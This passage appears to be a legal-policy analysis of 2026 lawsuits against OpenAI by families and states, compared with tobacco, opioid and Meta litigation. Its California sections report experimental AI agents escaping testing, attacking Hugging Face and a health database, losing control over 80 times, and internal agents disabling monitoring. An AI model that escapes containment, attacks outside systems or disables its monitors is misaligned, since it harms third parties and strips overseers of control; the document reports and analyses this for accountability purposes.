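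An unreleased model can't injure customers, but it can still harm outsiders, as OpenAI's experimental agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. The victim of such an attack could sue for negligence, but the products liability claims in *Raine* depend on OpenAI having put ChatGPT on the market. A developer could build excellent protections for teenagers and still test its most dangerous models carelessly.

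### What a verdict would have to establish

A large award alone would not show that user suits work as oversight. If all 33 families won $50 million each, the total would be $1.65 billion, about 0.2% of OpenAI's valuation in March 2026. More families would then sue, and punitive damages could multiply the cost, but OpenAI might still decide that paying was cheaper than slowing down.

It would matter far more if a jury found, in answer to a specific question, that the shortened safety review or the missing cutoff was a substantial factor in a death. Other developers would then know which decision had led to liability. A verdict based only on a failure to warn would be less useful, because OpenAI could comply by adding a warning. If OpenAI won on causation, the jury might never decide whether the design was defective, much as the jury in Musk's lawsuit never reached the question of OpenAI's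 mission.

The verdict would also have to survive an appeal. If California's Court of Appeal held in a published decision that ChatGPT is a product and that free speech does not protect its lack of a cutoff, that decision would bind the state's trial courts unless another appellate panel disagreed. An injunction that included the quarterly audits the Raines want would let someone outside OpenAI keep checking whether its safeguards work. A confidential settlement like Garcia's would leave all of these questions open for the next family that sues.

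## Do state suits reach the way AI is developed and tested?

The families suing over ChatGPT can object to tests that OpenAI skipped before a launch, but they have no claim over an experimental model that never reached a customer. A state can sue over both. Most of the states suing OpenAI mainly challenge what it told parents and other users, while California's whole suit centers on testing.

### The suits compared

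Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, and all except the fraudulent misrepresentation count also name Sam Altman personally. Eight states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Texas also sued in October. California followed on November 16 and Oregon on November 17, so at least twelve states now have cases against the company.

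| State and date | Claims | Alleged conduct | Remedies sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 1 | Four counts under the state's unfair trade practices law; negligence and gross negligence; design defect and failure to warn; fraudulent misrepresentation; public nuisance | Selling a chatbot that encourages self-harm and violence; collecting young children's data; falsely claiming adequate safety testing | Up to $10,000 per willful violation; damages; limits on data collection and safety claims; abatement |
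| Eight states, October 14 | Mainly consumer protection; privacy law in Montana; a separate count in Iowa on testing autonomous agents | Making unfounded safety claims; building dependency in users; collecting children's data; releasing models after too little testing | Each state's own remedies, which in consumer protection cases usually include penalties and injunctions |
| California, November 16 | Unfair competition; public nuisance | Testing dangerous models without adequate containment or monitoring; misleading the public about those tests | $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants; an injunction; surrender of profits; abatement |
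| Oregon, November 17 | Unlawful Trade Practices Act | Telling parents that ChatGPT is safe for children while knowing that it lacks guardrails | $2.035 billion; stronger safeguards |

Outside California, testing is usually one of many issues raised in state suits. Bernard and Hendrix found that in the eight October suits, the states accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next without enough safety testing. The states also say OpenAI never fulfilled a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research.

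Florida calls it an unfair practice to offer a chatbot "without adequate safety testing" and a deceptive one to claim that the tests were adequate. In its design defect count, it also argues that OpenAI had a safer alternative: listening to its own scientists and keeping its safety research teams. Courts normally expect an alternative design to be a different version of the product, such as a saw with a guard, so a judge may well reject this argument. If a judge accepted it, a jury could decide whether a developer's research organization was good enough.

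Kentucky's suit against Character.AI extends to training data. The state objects to the company's alleged use of models trained on "vast, uncurated internet data sets", according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

### Why a state needs less proof than a user

The Raines have to show that a particular defect in ChatGPT was a substantial factor in their son's death. Florida's deception claim requires much less. Under the state's trade practices law, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. The state doesn't have to prove that any parent read the statement, believed it and then lost a child.

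Oregon's suit against OpenAI shows that a state can sue without identifying an injured person. Its attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said no specific incident in the state had led his office to sue, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). A private plaintiff who admitted this would have no case. Rayfield argues that OpenAI is "lying to parents", as Duncan (2026) puts it in *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*. Oregon can try to prove that by comparing what OpenAI told parents with how its product behaves. For example, the state alleges that the teen version of ChatGPT did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide or eating disorders.

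To win a public nuisance claim, the state has to prove harm or a serious threat to the community as a whole. It could rely on injury statistics, expert testimony and the company's own records without connecting each injury to a particular conversation. Florida has also brought five ordinary tort claims, including negligence and design defect. These are probably the weakest part of its suit, because they have many of the same causation problems as the families' cases.

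### What counts as one violation

A state can also collect a penalty for every violation. In Florida the maximum is $10,000 if the violation was willful. The state can show willfulness without proving that the company knew its conduct was unfair or deceptive, as long as it should have known. The law leaves the judge to decide how to count violations.

Suppose OpenAI ran five misleading advertisements about safety in Florida, and 100,000 people subscribed after seeing them. The maximum penalty for the same deception would be $50,000 (5 × $10,000) if the judge counts each advertisement as a violation, or $1 billion (100,000 × $10,000) if the judge counts each subscriber.

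Judges can also set a penalty below the maximum. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted brochures, instructions and other communications separately and imposed a $1,250 penalty for each. The state did not have to prove that any particular patient had relied on them. At $1,250 for each of the 100,000 subscribers in the example, OpenAI would owe $125 million.

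Oregon seems to have already decided how to count violations. OPB describes the $2.035 billion as damages, but it is exactly 81,400 times $25,000, Oregon's maximum penalty for a willful violation. OpenAI can contest the count, and it could argue that a penalty this large violates the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

### California's case against the tests

After OpenAI's experimental agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a coalition of attorneys general said the incident showed that OpenAI had failed to test its technology responsibly, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. California sued the company. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models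 without the necessary safeguards.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in its public models but omits or removes them during training and experiments. The state says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI has since told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta argues that the attack was therefore "entirely foreseeable".

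His unfair competition claim relies on a broad statute that forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. "Fraudulent" here means only that the public is likely to be deceived. California can therefore argue that OpenAI's assurances about secure, monitored testing misled customers about how it makes its products. The state has a good precedent in a 2002 case, in which its supreme court let a plaintiff sue Nike over statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court treated the statements as commercial speech, which has less protection than political speech, because Nike was addressing its customers.

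California can use a deception claim to punish OpenAI for describing its tests inaccurately, but not for testing carelessly. To challenge the testing itself, the state needs the ban on unfair practices. Some California courts apply this ban by weighing a practice's harm against its usefulness, so a judge could ask whether OpenAI gained enough from its experiments to justify the danger to outsiders.

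California has a much better argument about containment and monitoring than about the removal of safeguards during testing. A developer often has good reason to remove safeguards during a test. If a model refuses every dangerous request, its developer can't find out what it could do for someone who gets around the refusals. A rule that kept all safeguards on would make testing less informative and might make released models more dangerous. But OpenAI can strengthen containment and monitoring without learning any less about its models.

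### Nuisance law and escaped agents

California law defines a public nuisance broadly, as anything that harms health or obstructs the free use of property and affects a considerable number of people at once. Courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. Traditional cases involve smoke from a factory or explosives stored near houses. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing similarly puts outsiders at risk, since any product or service that relies on a computer or an internet connection could be harmed if the company loses control again.

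Critics of modern nuisance suits say that states use them to avoid the requirements of products liability. This is a reasonable objection to Florida's nuisance claim, which concerns a chatbot that people choose to use. It applies much less to California's claim, because Hugging Face did not choose to take part in OpenAI's experiment, and a dangerous activity that escapes onto other people's property is close to what nuisance law has always covered.

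The difficult part is showing that a public right was violated. A factory's smoke affects everyone nearby, but the July attack hit one company, Hugging Face, and a court could treat it as a private wrong for that company to sue over. California answers that OpenAI and others have found similar attacks since, including one on a foreign government's health database. The state would still have to show that these incidents amount to a substantial threat to the public. That will be hard if most of the 80 losses of control were brief and harmless, and much easier if several nearly reached a hospital or a power company. The public doesn't know which is closer to true, partly because OpenAI has resisted the state's subpoenas.

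### What abatement could mean

The civil penalties would be trivial if the judge counted incidents. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. For 80 losses of control, that comes to:

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

The total would be far larger if the judge counted every Californian who received a misleading statement about testing. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the risky practices. But an experimental model has no customers, so the state would have to connect the tests to money OpenAI earned from later products.

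Abatement and the injunction matter more for safety than the money does. A judge could order OpenAI to keep experimental agents off the public internet, have people monitor the tests at all times, and notify victims within hours. An outside inspector could check that it complied. The judge could also make OpenAI pay into a fund that helps others secure their systems, which would fit Bonta's complaint that the public should not bear this cost.

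Local governments in California obtained a similar fund from former makers of lead paint. A trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion to find and remove the hazards. In 2017 an appeals court agreed that the companies were liable, because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous, but it narrowed the order. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019. The paint stayed much the same during the 19 years the case took, but OpenAI's models and test environments change every few months, so an order that fits them today could soon be out of date.

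An order also has to be specific enough for a judge to punish disobedience. "Use adequate safeguards" is too vague, and a judge probably doesn't know enough to write a detailed technical rule. A sensible compromise would be to start with OpenAI's own promises. Headwaters Wire reports that California accuses the company of failing to set up the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework. A judge could order OpenAI to set up that monitoring and could appoint an expert to report on its progress.

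### OpenAI's defenses

OpenAI says the state has singled it out. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. He also said that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards since July and published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, cites testimony to Congress by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that many frontier companies mainly use other AI systems to monitor their test models, or rely on instructions in prompts to restrain them. If OpenAI's practice was typical, it can argue that the practice was not unreasonable. But courts don't have to accept an industry's custom as adequate. The argument also helps California show that the danger was foreseeable,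 and it doesn't answer the accusation that OpenAI misdescribed its own tests.

OpenAI's improvements are a better defense against an injunction, since a court has less reason to order a company to do what it is already doing. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models on September 25, but the pause ended on October 1. In early October, according to Boone, the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring. California will use that report as evidence that the danger continues.

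OpenAI will probably also argue that nobody subscribes to ChatGPT because of a statement about test environments. This may be true of a student who wants help with an essay, but a bank that gives OpenAI's agents access to its systems has good reason to care about such a statement.

Developers would also likely argue that California's legislature has already written rules for frontier AI, and that a judge should not use a general statute to add stricter ones. The state's supreme court held in 1999 that plaintiffs can't use the unfair competition law against conduct that the legislature has specifically permitted, but it did not extend that protection to conduct that the legislature has merely failed to prohibit. This defense would probably fail because the state's AI safety law does not permit a developer to lose control of its agents.

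### Enforcing a developer's own framework

The same law, SB 53, gives California a more direct way to challenge testing, because it requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. A framework must cover both the internal use and the release of the company's models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The state can seek a penalty for a breach even if nobody is hurt.

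Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a person will review every alert from its internal agents within an hour, but its records show that nobody reviewed any for a week. The attorney general would have to prove that the law covers the company and the model, that the framework contained the promise, and that the company broke it. The court would then set a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation was. If it found 80 separate violations, the maximum would be $80 million, compared with $400,000 under California's unfair competition penalties for the same number of incidents.

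The title page of California's November complaint cites only the unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, which did not happen at Hugging Face. A developer can also violate SB 53 by breaking its own framework, even if no one is hurt, but that depends on how the framework is worded. OpenAI wrote a narrower framework for SB 53, so the monitoring commitment in its older Preparedness Framework may not be enforceable under the statute. Under the unfair competition law, Bonta can instead treat the older document as a misleading statement.

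The rule that only the attorney general can sue for these penalties has a reasonable purpose. If anyone could sue over every missed step in a framework, developers would write frameworks that promised almost nothing. But the rule also makes enforcement depend on one elected official with a limited staff. Employees have their own right to sue only when a developer retaliates against them for reporting a serious danger.

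A private plaintiff might try bringing an unfair competition claim in California, where courts sometimes let people base such a claim on a violation of another statute, even one that gives them no right to sue. The developer would reply that the legislature deliberately reserved enforcement for the state. The plaintiff would also have to show a loss of money or property and could not win damages. Hugging Face might be able to show such a loss if it paid to repair its systems, but few members of the public could.

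### Federal override and limits on liability

Congress could end some of these suits by overriding state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a general override.

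In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers for what other people do with their models. The proposal would let states keep enforcing general laws against fraud and laws that protect consumers and children. Under that rule, Oregon's suit over what OpenAI told parents would probably survive, but SB 53 would be at serious risk of being overridden because it regulates development directly.

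California's November suit would fall in between. Unfair competition and nuisance are general laws, but an order telling OpenAI how to contain its experimental models would look very much like regulation of AI development. OpenAI could argue that Congress meant to prevent such regulation, whether it came from an agency or a judge. The deception claim would be less vulnerable to that argument. A federal override could therefore let states punish false statements about testing but not require better tests.

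Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would limit liability rather than state regulation. It would protect a developer from some civil suits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, makes a mistake while using the developer's AI, but only if the developer had first published information about how the model works and where it fails. The act would have little effect on the state suits, which mainly concern ordinary consumers and OpenAI's own experiments. The AI LEAD Act would instead expand liability by treating AI systems as products under federal law and giving attorneys general another way to sue.

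### What the first rulings could show

The most informative early ruling in the San Francisco case would be on a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss. If the judge let the nuisance claim proceed, every developer that tests dangerous models in California would have to consider the risk of a similar claim. If the judge kept only the deception claim, OpenAI could reduce its legal risk by saying less about its tests. SB 53 would then matter more, because it requires developers to publish their safety practices.

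Iowa's count about autonomous agents would show whether a state can challenge tests conducted elsewhere. OpenAI can argue that Iowa has no authority to regulate a laboratory in San Francisco, although agents that reach the internet can cause harm in any state.

The Florida judge may have to decide early whether Altman, who lives in California, must defend the case in Florida. Florida alleges that he personally pushed GPT-4o's release without sufficient safety review. If the court kept him in the case on that basis, executives would have a personal reason to hesitate before shortening a test. To hold him liable, Florida would still need evidence of what he decided and what his staff had told him.

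## What tobacco, opioid and social media litigation changed

The states suing OpenAI are using a method that attorneys general developed against cigarette makers in the 1990s and have since used against opioid companies and Meta. A state sues over harm to its residents or its budget, often hires private lawyers to help, and uses discovery to find out what the company knew. The company then settles by paying money and making promises about its future conduct. All three campaigns produced settlements worth billions, but some led to much more change than others.

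In *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation* (2021), Stanford law professors Engstrom and Rabin compare the tobacco and opioid cases. They think lawsuits can be a "catalyst" for regulation but not a replacement for it. A suit can draw attention to a harm and reveal information a company has hidden. The public may then turn against the industry, which makes it easier for politicians to act. They accept that this happens only some of the time, and that other suits have no effect on policy or provoke a backlash, as the suits against gun makers did.

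### Forty years of failed tobacco suits

Ira Lowe, a factory worker with lung cancer, brought the first suit against a cigarette company in 1954, soon after magazines and newspapers began to report a link between smoking and the disease. Smokers and their families filed hundreds more over the next four decades (estimates range from about 300 to 800), but none of them won a lasting victory.

A 1977 tobacco industry memo told lawyers to "refuse to settle any case for any amount", since one payment might bring thousands of new claims. The companies' lawyers questioned plaintiffs' neighbors, former spouses and childhood friends while refusing to answer simple questions about the companies. They questioned Rose Cipollone, a smoker with lung cancer, for four days, on subjects as trivial as whether she bit her fingernails. A jury awarded $400,000 in her case, but appeals led to an order for a second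 trial. Her family dropped the suit in 1992, after its lawyers had spent more than $500,000 of their own money.

Protective orders raised the cost further. A lawyer who obtained documents in one case could not show them to a lawyer in another, so each family had to pay to find the same evidence. The families suing over ChatGPT in San Francisco are better off in this respect because their cases are coordinated.

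Juries also blamed smokers for smoking. The companies argued in court that smokers had known the risks, while publicly denying that cigarettes caused cancer. OpenAI's defense against the Raines, which emphasizes that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, partly resembles this argument. It may work less well, because jurors are slower to blame a 16-year-old and can read what the chatbot wrote to him. An adult plaintiff who ignored warnings and worked around the safeguards would face much the same blame as the smokers did.

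In 1994 plaintiffs' lawyers tried two new approaches against tobacco companies. About 60 law firms contributed $100,000 each to a class action for some 90 million smokers, but an appeals court broke up the class two years later because state laws differed too much. Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, took the other approach and sued to recover what the state had spent on treating poor smokers. Because the plaintiff was a state and not a smoker, the companies could not argue that it had chosen the risk. The state also had experienced private lawyers working for a contingency fee. By the summer of 1997 most states had filed similar suits.

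Individual smokers have done better since then, particularly in Florida. The state's supreme court threw out the $145 billion punitive award in 2006 but kept several of the jury's findings, including that nicotine is addictive and that the companies had concealed the dangers of smoking. Later plaintiffs did not have to prove these things again. By July 2019, courts had tried 258 of their cases. The plaintiffs and the companies had each won 102, and 54 had ended in mistrials.

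A similar shortcut would help the families suing OpenAI, but they would still have to prove part of their case individually. If the first jury found ChatGPT's design defective and the courts let later families rely on that finding, each family would still have to prove what the defect did to their own relative. The Florida record suggests this would remain difficult.

### What the 1998 settlement did to smoking

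The tobacco companies and the states first negotiated a more ambitious deal, worth $368.5 billion. It would have let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate nicotine and set targets for reducing underage smoking. In return, the companies would have received broad protection from class actions. The deal needed approval from Congress and did not get it.

Tobacco companies and 46 states reached the Master Settlement Agreement in November 1998 without needing Congress to act. The companies promised those states about $206 billion over 25 years, in addition to roughly $40 billion for the four states that had settled earlier. They also gave up billboards and advertising aimed at children, and closed the lobbying and research groups through which they had disputed the science. But the agreement could not give the FDA power over cigarettes. The agency had tried to claim that power in 1996,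 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency in 2000, and Congress granted the power in 2009.

The settlement reduced smoking mainly by making cigarettes more expensive. Prices rose by more than $1.10 a pack between 1998 and 2000, considerably more than the sales-based payments cost, which was about 40 cents. Studies generally find that a 10% price increase reduces smoking by 3% to 5%. A pack cost about $2.20 in 1998, so a $1.10 increase, or 50%, should have cut smoking by about 15% to 25%. The full effect takes years because many smokers are addicted.

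The US adult smoking rate fell by roughly half a percentage point a year both before and after the 1998 settlement, from about 42% in the early 1960s to about 24% in 1998 and 14% by 2019. Smoking might have declined more slowly without the price increase that followed the settlement, but taxes, public smoking bans and health campaigns were also reducing it.

Much less of the settlement money went to tobacco control than most people had expected. From 2000 to 2019, the states spent 2.6% of their revenue from the settlement and tobacco taxes on helping people quit or preventing them from starting. North Carolina gave $42 million to tobacco farmers for modernization and marketing. The agreement allowed this because it did not say how states had to spend the money. Engstrom and Rabin mention the fair defense that states had paid smokers' medical bills with money they could have spent on roads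 or schools, so they could reasonably spend the repayment on those things. That makes sense if the aim was to repay taxpayers, but the states had also said they were suing to protect public health.

The agreement also protected the settling companies from new rivals. If they lost more than two percentage points of market share and the agreement was a significant cause, their payments would fall by three percent for each further point they lost. Suppose their share fell from 99% to 92%. Two of those seven points would not count, so the payments could fall by:

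(7 − 2) × 3% = 15%

A state could avoid its share of the cut by passing and diligently enforcing a law that made other cigarette companies put a similar amount per pack into escrow, as security against future claims. Nearly every state did. States that had sued the big cigarette companies now had a financial reason to protect those companies' market share, and every state would lose revenue if people smoked less. Even if the harm to competition was small, as Viscusi and Hersch's findings suggest, this is a bad incentive to build into any settlement with a company the state is supposed to police.

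### The document archive

The most successful part of the tobacco settlement was the disclosure of the companies' documents, which cost the companies very little. They agreed to support ending the protective orders that covered the documents and to post the documents online at their own expense for twelve years. The University of California, San Francisco, keeps them in a public archive, which had grown to nearly 15 million documents by 2019.

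These records established that the companies had manipulated the nicotine in cigarettes, paid for research intended to create doubt about the dangers of smoking, and studied teenagers as "replacement" smokers for customers who died or quit. By 2019, researchers and journalists had used the archive for more than a thousand papers, news reports, documentaries and government publications. The records also helped later plaintiffs, who no longer had to fight for the evidence that earlier families could not share.

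A settlement can keep evidence from the public. In 2015, Kentucky settled with Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, for $24 million and agreed to destroy the company documents it held. Later opioid settlements allowed more disclosure, and the University of California, San Francisco now runs an archive of opioid company records with Johns Hopkins University.

A clause requiring the company to release documents is one of the easiest things for an attorney general to copy from earlier settlements into one with an AI developer. Some material would have to stay secret, such as model weights and instructions for getting around safeguards. But test results, staff warnings and minutes of release decisions would be useful to researchers long after the company had retired the models they describe. The state has to ask for these documents before it settles, because it loses its leverage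 afterward.

A court victory can take years to reach the public. The federal government sued the cigarette companies for racketeering in 1999 and won before Judge Gladys Kessler in 2006. An earlier ruling had barred the government from recovering the companies' past profits, so the remedies mainly concerned future conduct. One remedy required the companies to publish corrections about the dangers of smoking. They fought over the wording for so long that the corrections did not begin to appear in newspapers and on television until November 2017.

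### Opioids: from patients to governments

The FDA approved OxyContin in 1995 and let Purdue say that the drug's slow release was believed to make it less attractive to people who abused drugs. No clinical trial supported this belief. By 2000, news reports described people crushing the pills to get the whole dose at once.

Patients and their families filed more than 1,400 suits against Purdue between 2001 and early 2007, and the company fought them much as the cigarette companies had fought smokers. It described plaintiffs as criminals and addicts, and in 2003 it issued a press release headed "65-0" to celebrate the number of cases courts had dismissed. In 2007 it paid $75 million to about 5,000 people, an average of $15,000 each, but the terms were confidential and the payment did not make the news.

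Governments did not do much better at first. In May 2007, Purdue settled with 26 states and the District of Columbia for $19.5 million, less than three days of OxyContin sales at the 2009 rate. The same month, it pleaded guilty to a federal felony for misleading marketing and agreed to pay about $600 million. Opioid prescriptions still kept rising until 2010. A company can admit to a crime, pay several governments and still profit from the product if the penalties are small compared with its sales.

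The second wave of suits began in 2014. More than 2,700 governments and other bodies, most of them cities, counties and Native American tribes, eventually sued in federal court, and nearly every state brought its own case. They sued distributors and pharmacies as well as drug makers. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson and the three largest distributors offered $26 billion to settle, and later settlements with pharmacies and other drug makers took the total above $50 billion.

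The negotiators of the $26 billion opioid deal had learned from the tobacco settlement, which had no rules on how governments spent the money. The opioid deal requires governments to spend at least 85% of the money on dealing with the opioid crisis, for example on treatment or on drugs that reverse an overdose. The definition of this spending is broad enough to include some policing, and governments must report publicly only on money they spend for other purposes. The deal is still much better than one with no spending rules.

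Cities and counties created a problem for opioid companies that tobacco companies never had. The 2,700 plaintiffs were only about a tenth of the governments that could have sued, so a company could settle with all of them and still face new suits from the rest. The states addressed this by offering local governments a share of the money if they joined the settlement. An AI developer faces a similar problem today, because a settlement with twelve states would not stop the other states, or families and school districts in any state, from suing.

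### The pill data

The most useful evidence in the opioid cases came from a government database in which the Drug Enforcement Administration tracks every opioid shipment from factory to pharmacy. Plaintiffs obtained the data in discovery under a protective order, and The Washington Post and the owner of a West Virginia newspaper went to court to make it public. After an appeals court ruled in their favor in June 2019, the Post reported that companies had shipped 76 billion pills between 2006 and 2012.

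The opioid shipment data let anyone look up how many pills had gone to a particular county and which companies had sent them. It also changed the public's idea of who was responsible. Purdue had sold only about 3% of the opioids prescribed in those years, while Walgreens had handled nearly one in five of the most commonly abused pills.

The DEA had this information throughout the crisis, but a 2018 congressional report found that the agency had not actively used the database to look for suspicious patterns as the epidemic worsened. Regulators could likewise fail to act on the data they collect under AI laws that require developers to report incidents to a state agency. If those reports stay confidential, a lawsuit may be the only way for the public to learn that an agency had the warning signs and did nothing.

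### The Oklahoma reversal and Purdue's owners

Oklahoma was the first state to take an opioid company to trial. In 2019 a judge found that Johnson & Johnson's misleading marketing had created a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay $465 million. The state's supreme court reversed the judgment in November 2021. It held that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product, partly because the company had no control over the pills after selling them. It also thought that courts should leave policy problems of this size to legislators.

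The companies went ahead with their $26 billion opioid settlement despite a win in Oklahoma, because that win did not end the thousands of cases pending under other states' laws. A weak legal theory can still produce a large settlement if enough plaintiffs use it, which can be seen as either the strength of these campaigns or their main flaw.

The Oklahoma court's reasoning about control helps some AI plaintiffs. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can change it, monitor it or cut off a user at any time. It was also running the experimental agents that attacked Hugging Face. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is much closer to Johnson & Johnson's position, because it cannot control what people do with their copies. Florida's nuisance claim would still face the objection that users chose to use ChatGPT.

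Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, after its owners, the Sackler family, had taken about $11 billion out of the company over roughly a decade. The Sacklers did not file for bankruptcy themselves, but they offered up to $6 billion toward a settlement if the court would protect them from civil suits over opioids, including suits by people who had not agreed to the deal.

Supporters of the Purdue Pharma bankruptcy deal said it would get money to victims and treatment programs quickly, while separate suits against the Sackler family might take years and recover less. Opponents objected that the Sacklers would get the main benefit of bankruptcy without giving up most of their wealth. In June 2024, the Supreme Court sided with the opponents 5–4, holding that bankruptcy law does not let a court cancel victims' claims against people who are not bankrupt unless the victims consent. Under the replacement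 plan, which a judge approved in November 2025, the family agreed to pay up to $7 billion, and victims who reject the deal can still sue.

The opponents got more money and kept people's right to sue, but victims who had already waited years had to wait longer. The ruling would matter in AI if a developer caused a disaster it could not pay for and went bankrupt. Its founders or investors might offer money in return for immunity, but they could no longer use the company's bankruptcy to impose that deal on victims who refused it.

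### The social media verdicts

The social media cases moved faster. In May 2021, a coalition of 44 attorneys general urged Facebook to drop its plan for a children's version of Instagram, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). Nearly every attorney general in the country then worked together on an investigation, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice. In October 2023, 33 states jointly sued Meta, accusing it of designing features that led children to use its apps compulsively.

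Meta had marked much of the evidence as confidential, so the public first saw a 233-page complaint with many paragraphs blacked out. The next month, Meta agreed to unseal many of those paragraphs. According to Axios' *How Washington and other states say Meta knowingly hurt kids* (2023), the states alleged that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had vetoed a ban on image filters that imitate plastic surgery, although the company had consulted 21 independent experts about the possible harm to teenagers.

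The first verdicts came in March 2026. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties for violating the state's consumer protection law. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had started using their apps as a child. In August, a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to repair the harm to young people in New Mexico, bringing the company's total in that state to nearly $1 billion.

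Smokers waited more than 40 years for a verdict comparable to the $6 million one in the social media litigation. The social media plaintiffs had several advantages over smokers: many had been children when the harm began, well-funded lawyers coordinated their cases, and they challenged the design of the apps rather than what other users had posted. Families suing over chatbots have the same advantages. Although $6 million is a negligible sum for Meta, the verdict mattered because several thousand similar cases were pending.

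### What Meta agreed to

The states' trial against Meta began on August 18, 2026, in Oakland before Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who had presided over Musk's case against OpenAI that spring. Meta settled eight days later with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. Meta did not admit wrongdoing.

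The main settlement is worth up to $17.1 billion, of which $12 billion is guaranteed. Meta will pay the guaranteed part in ten yearly installments of about $1.2 billion, each roughly 1% of its total costs in 2025, which were about $118 billion. The states must classify at least half of the money as restitution and repair, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. Companies can generally deduct such payments from their taxable income. At the 21% federal rate, deducting $6 billion, half the guaranteed amount, would save Meta nearly $1.3 billion.

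These payments will not discourage use as the tobacco payments did. Facebook and Instagram are free, so Meta has no price to raise, and it owes the same amount however many hours teenagers spend on its apps. The settlement's spending terms are closer to those of the tobacco agreement than to those of the opioid settlements, because they list possible uses for the money without requiring them.

Whether teenagers are any safer therefore depends on the conduct terms, most of which last ten years. The main ones, as described in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), are:

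- Users under 18 get two hours a day by default and no access from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these limits.
- Meta must silence notifications to them at night and during school hours, and hide the number of likes.
- Meta must stop offering them the cosmetic surgery filters.
- They can choose a feed that no algorithm has personalized for them.
- Meta must detect users under 18, remove those under 13, and answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.
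- Meta must not make misleading statements about its safety features.

A state can verify that Meta follows most of these limits without deciding how much social media is good for a child. The limits are much more precise than OpenAI's promise to California that it will "continue to undertake measures" to protect teenagers. But Meta can keep the endless scrolling that many critics consider the most addictive feature, and a teenager who gets past the age check avoids all the limits.

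The settlement is a consent judgment, and only the governments that signed it can ask a court to enforce it. It gives private plaintiffs no new right to sue, but the states did not give up anyone else's claims, so individuals and school districts can continue their own suits. Those suits matter because none of the $12 billion goes directly to the teenagers who were harmed.

Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, points out that any voluntary settlement is a compromise and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied with one. That reasonably answers complaints about what the states failed to get, but it does not excuse the lack of public input. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal for 27 states on the day it was announced, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026). A settlement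 that sets daily limits for millions of teenagers should probably have gone through public comment first.

### The auditor and the rivals

*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes how an independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general choose the auditor together. The auditor can interview Meta's staff, examine its systems, raw data and internal documents, and take concerns straight to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

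Swift (2026) points out that New Mexico won its case, but the court order did not include an auditor. A company may accept closer supervision in a settlement than a judge would impose after a trial, because the company gets something in return. This is a reason to settle some AI cases, even though a settlement leaves the legal questions open.

The states will have to keep the audit reports confidential, and the public will see only summaries. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies social media, objects that parents won't be able to use the data to judge for themselves how safe the apps are. Some secrecy is reasonable, since the reports will contain information about children and ways around the age checks. But without the figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the attorneys general are enforcing the deal. OpenAI's critics already have the same problem with its restructuring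 agreements. The audits also last only five years, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*, so nobody will audit Meta during the second half of the ten-year term. Meta will also share data with a new research foundation, but only from users who consent, who may differ from the teenagers most at risk.

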